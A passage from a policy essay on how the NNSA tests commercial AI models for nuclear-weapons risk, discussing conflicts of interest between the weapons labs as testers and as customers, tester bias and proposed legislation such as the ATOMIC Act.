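Some laboratories already had commercial models. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its o1 model or a similar one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. According to Engadget, OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. When Livermore expanded access to Claude to about 10,000 people, Anthropic announced that the model would support research in several fields, including nuclear deterrence.

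The cloud environment that the NNSA built with Amazon could make commercial AI easier to use on secret work. NNSA (2026) says the environment will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and that its uses will include product development, simulation and data analysis. FedScoop reported that Williams also wants the government to buy technology faster, because purchases that take five to seven years could not keep up with industry.

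The companies tend to present testing and sales as parts of one relationship. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier next to the introduction of Claude at Livermore when it described its past projects with the Department of Energy. OpenAI and Google are also supporting the Genesis Mission, OpenAI with $200 million and Google with $150 million, according to CoinGape. A bad finding about any of the three companies' models would therefore be awkward for the department.

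### How interest could bend a judgement

The same understanding of weapon physics that makes a model useful to American designers makes it dangerous if a hostile state uses it. An expert who hopes to use the model might dismiss a good answer as luck, demand stronger evidence before calling the help significant, or postpone a new test until after a launch. Even an honest expert could do these things, because the results are often ambiguous and someone has to judge how much help is significant.

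The laboratories' interest as customers could affect the choice of remedy more than it would affect the test results. A developer could make its model less dangerous by leaving some nuclear science out of the training data, but that would make the model less useful to the laboratories. It could instead keep the knowledge and filter the public's requests, while giving cleared scientists an unfiltered version. The laboratories would have good reason to prefer the filter, even if removing the knowledge were safer. There is no evidence that this preference influenced the NNSA's work on Anthropic's classifier.

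Hostility could push the result the other way. Officials who wanted a reason to exclude a company could ask for a secret finding that its model was dangerous. Anthropic receives only general metrics from the NNSA, so it would have no transcript to use in disputing the finding. A court would also struggle to evaluate it. Lin rejected the Pentagon's claim that it feared sabotage partly because officials had acted as if they did not believe it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, and the government later kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. A judge could notice such contradictions in a nuclear case too, but would need the NNSA's own experts, or others with the same clearances, to explain whether Claude's answers were correct.

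Outsiders could at least dispute the June directive. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, many of whom had experience with competing models, wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good". People with comparable knowledge of weapon design are mostly current or former government employees, and the secrecy rules would prevent them from publishing such a comparison.

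How reliable each verdict is depends on which way the tester is biased. The table below illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that 10% of models are dangerous. A neutral tester identifies 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A friendly tester identifies 60% and wrongly flags 1%, while a hostile tester identifies 95% and wrongly flags 20%.

| Tester | Chance that a condemned model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
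|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67% | 1.2% |
| Friendly | 87% | 4.3% |
| Hostile | 35% | 0.7% |

A government warning about a model would therefore deserve more weight if the government were a satisfied customer of the developer than if it were an opponent, while reassurance would deserve the most trust when it came from an opponent. To use an NNSA verdict, readers would need to know what relations were like at the time of the test, which is one more reason to publish test dates, even months late.

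A dispute's effect on developers may be as important as its effect on testers. A company has little to gain from letting the government search a model without safeguards for dangers if officials might use the findings against it in an unrelated dispute. It could give the NNSA only the finished product, delay access or leave the arrangement. Neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part in tests under the June executive order, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a developer could drop out unnoticed.

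### Separating the testers from the buyers

The NNSA already partly separates model testing from warhead work. The official who spoke publicly for the agency about the Claude tests was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, and the agency requests money for model evaluations in its nonproliferation budget. Another office, Defense Programs, handles warhead work and has a separate budget. But both offices answer to Williams, who calls modernising the stockpile his foremost responsibility, and both depend on experts from the same three laboratories. A physicist could use a commercial model on a warhead project one month and grade that model the next. The NNSA is not known to have published any rule against this, or any requirement that graders disclose such work.

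Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated civil nuclear power, so Congress abolished it and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Complete separation would be harder when testing models for weapon knowledge, because a new testing agency would have to recruit from the weapons laboratories. The NNSA could still reduce the conflict with simpler rules. It could bar people from grading a model that their own project uses, and it could hide the developer's name from graders, although experienced users might recognise Claude's style.

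### Reasons to expect the testing to continue

The government kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In June a US official told AP that intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together with the company, and that the model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned that finding a weakness does not mean being able to exploit it. Officials evidently kept cooperating where they saw an advantage for themselves, even though the administration restricted Anthropic's new models that same month.

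The comparison with cybersecurity testing is encouraging, though the government has less incentive to test models for nuclear risk. A test that finds vulnerabilities in the government's own networks gives agencies results they can use immediately. A test for nuclear risk mainly produces a warning about what other people might do, and officials can put it off more easily.

The NNSA has its own reasons to judge accurately. It responds to nuclear threats, so it would have to deal with the consequences of wrongly clearing a model. False alarms could also deprive its laboratories of a useful tool and make developers less willing to submit models again. These incentives favour accuracy in the long run, but they may be weaker during a political crisis, when an official can lose a job within days and a testing error may go undiscovered for years.

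Buying commercial models also makes testing easier, because testers and government customers both need secure computers, company staff with security clearances and a legal way to bring a model into a classified facility. OpenAI, for example, promised to provide cleared researchers to advise on the laboratories' use of its models. If the NNSA had refused to be a customer in order to stay independent, it might have had to arrange all this just for testing.

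Neither side depends heavily on doing business with the other. CoinGape reports that federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so a threat to cancel them would put limited pressure on the company. An order like the June directive, which led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, is a much stronger threat. The Pentagon's technology chief said in June that his department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, so the NNSA could presumably replace Claude as well.

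### What a law could fix

The president can currently disrupt the testing with a social media post. The ATOMIC Act, the House bill on testing models for nuclear risk, would require the NNSA to evaluate advanced models and developers to give it access. If Congress passed the bill, an order to cut off one company would conflict with a statute, and a court could set the order aside for that reason without deciding whether the president meant to punish the company for its opinions.

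A legal duty to test would not guarantee good tests. A hostile administration could formally obey the law while assigning too few experts, delaying the work or giving one developer more attention than its competitors. The law would also need careful drafting. In the litigation over Anthropic, two judges and a dissenter disagreed about a single verb.

Compulsory access would also remove a developer's main protection against unfair treatment, the freedom to stop cooperating. Congress could compensate by requiring the NNSA to use the same tests for every comparable model and by letting developers appeal to a second team of cleared experts. It could also require the agency to explain to Congress why it missed any required test. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in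 August.
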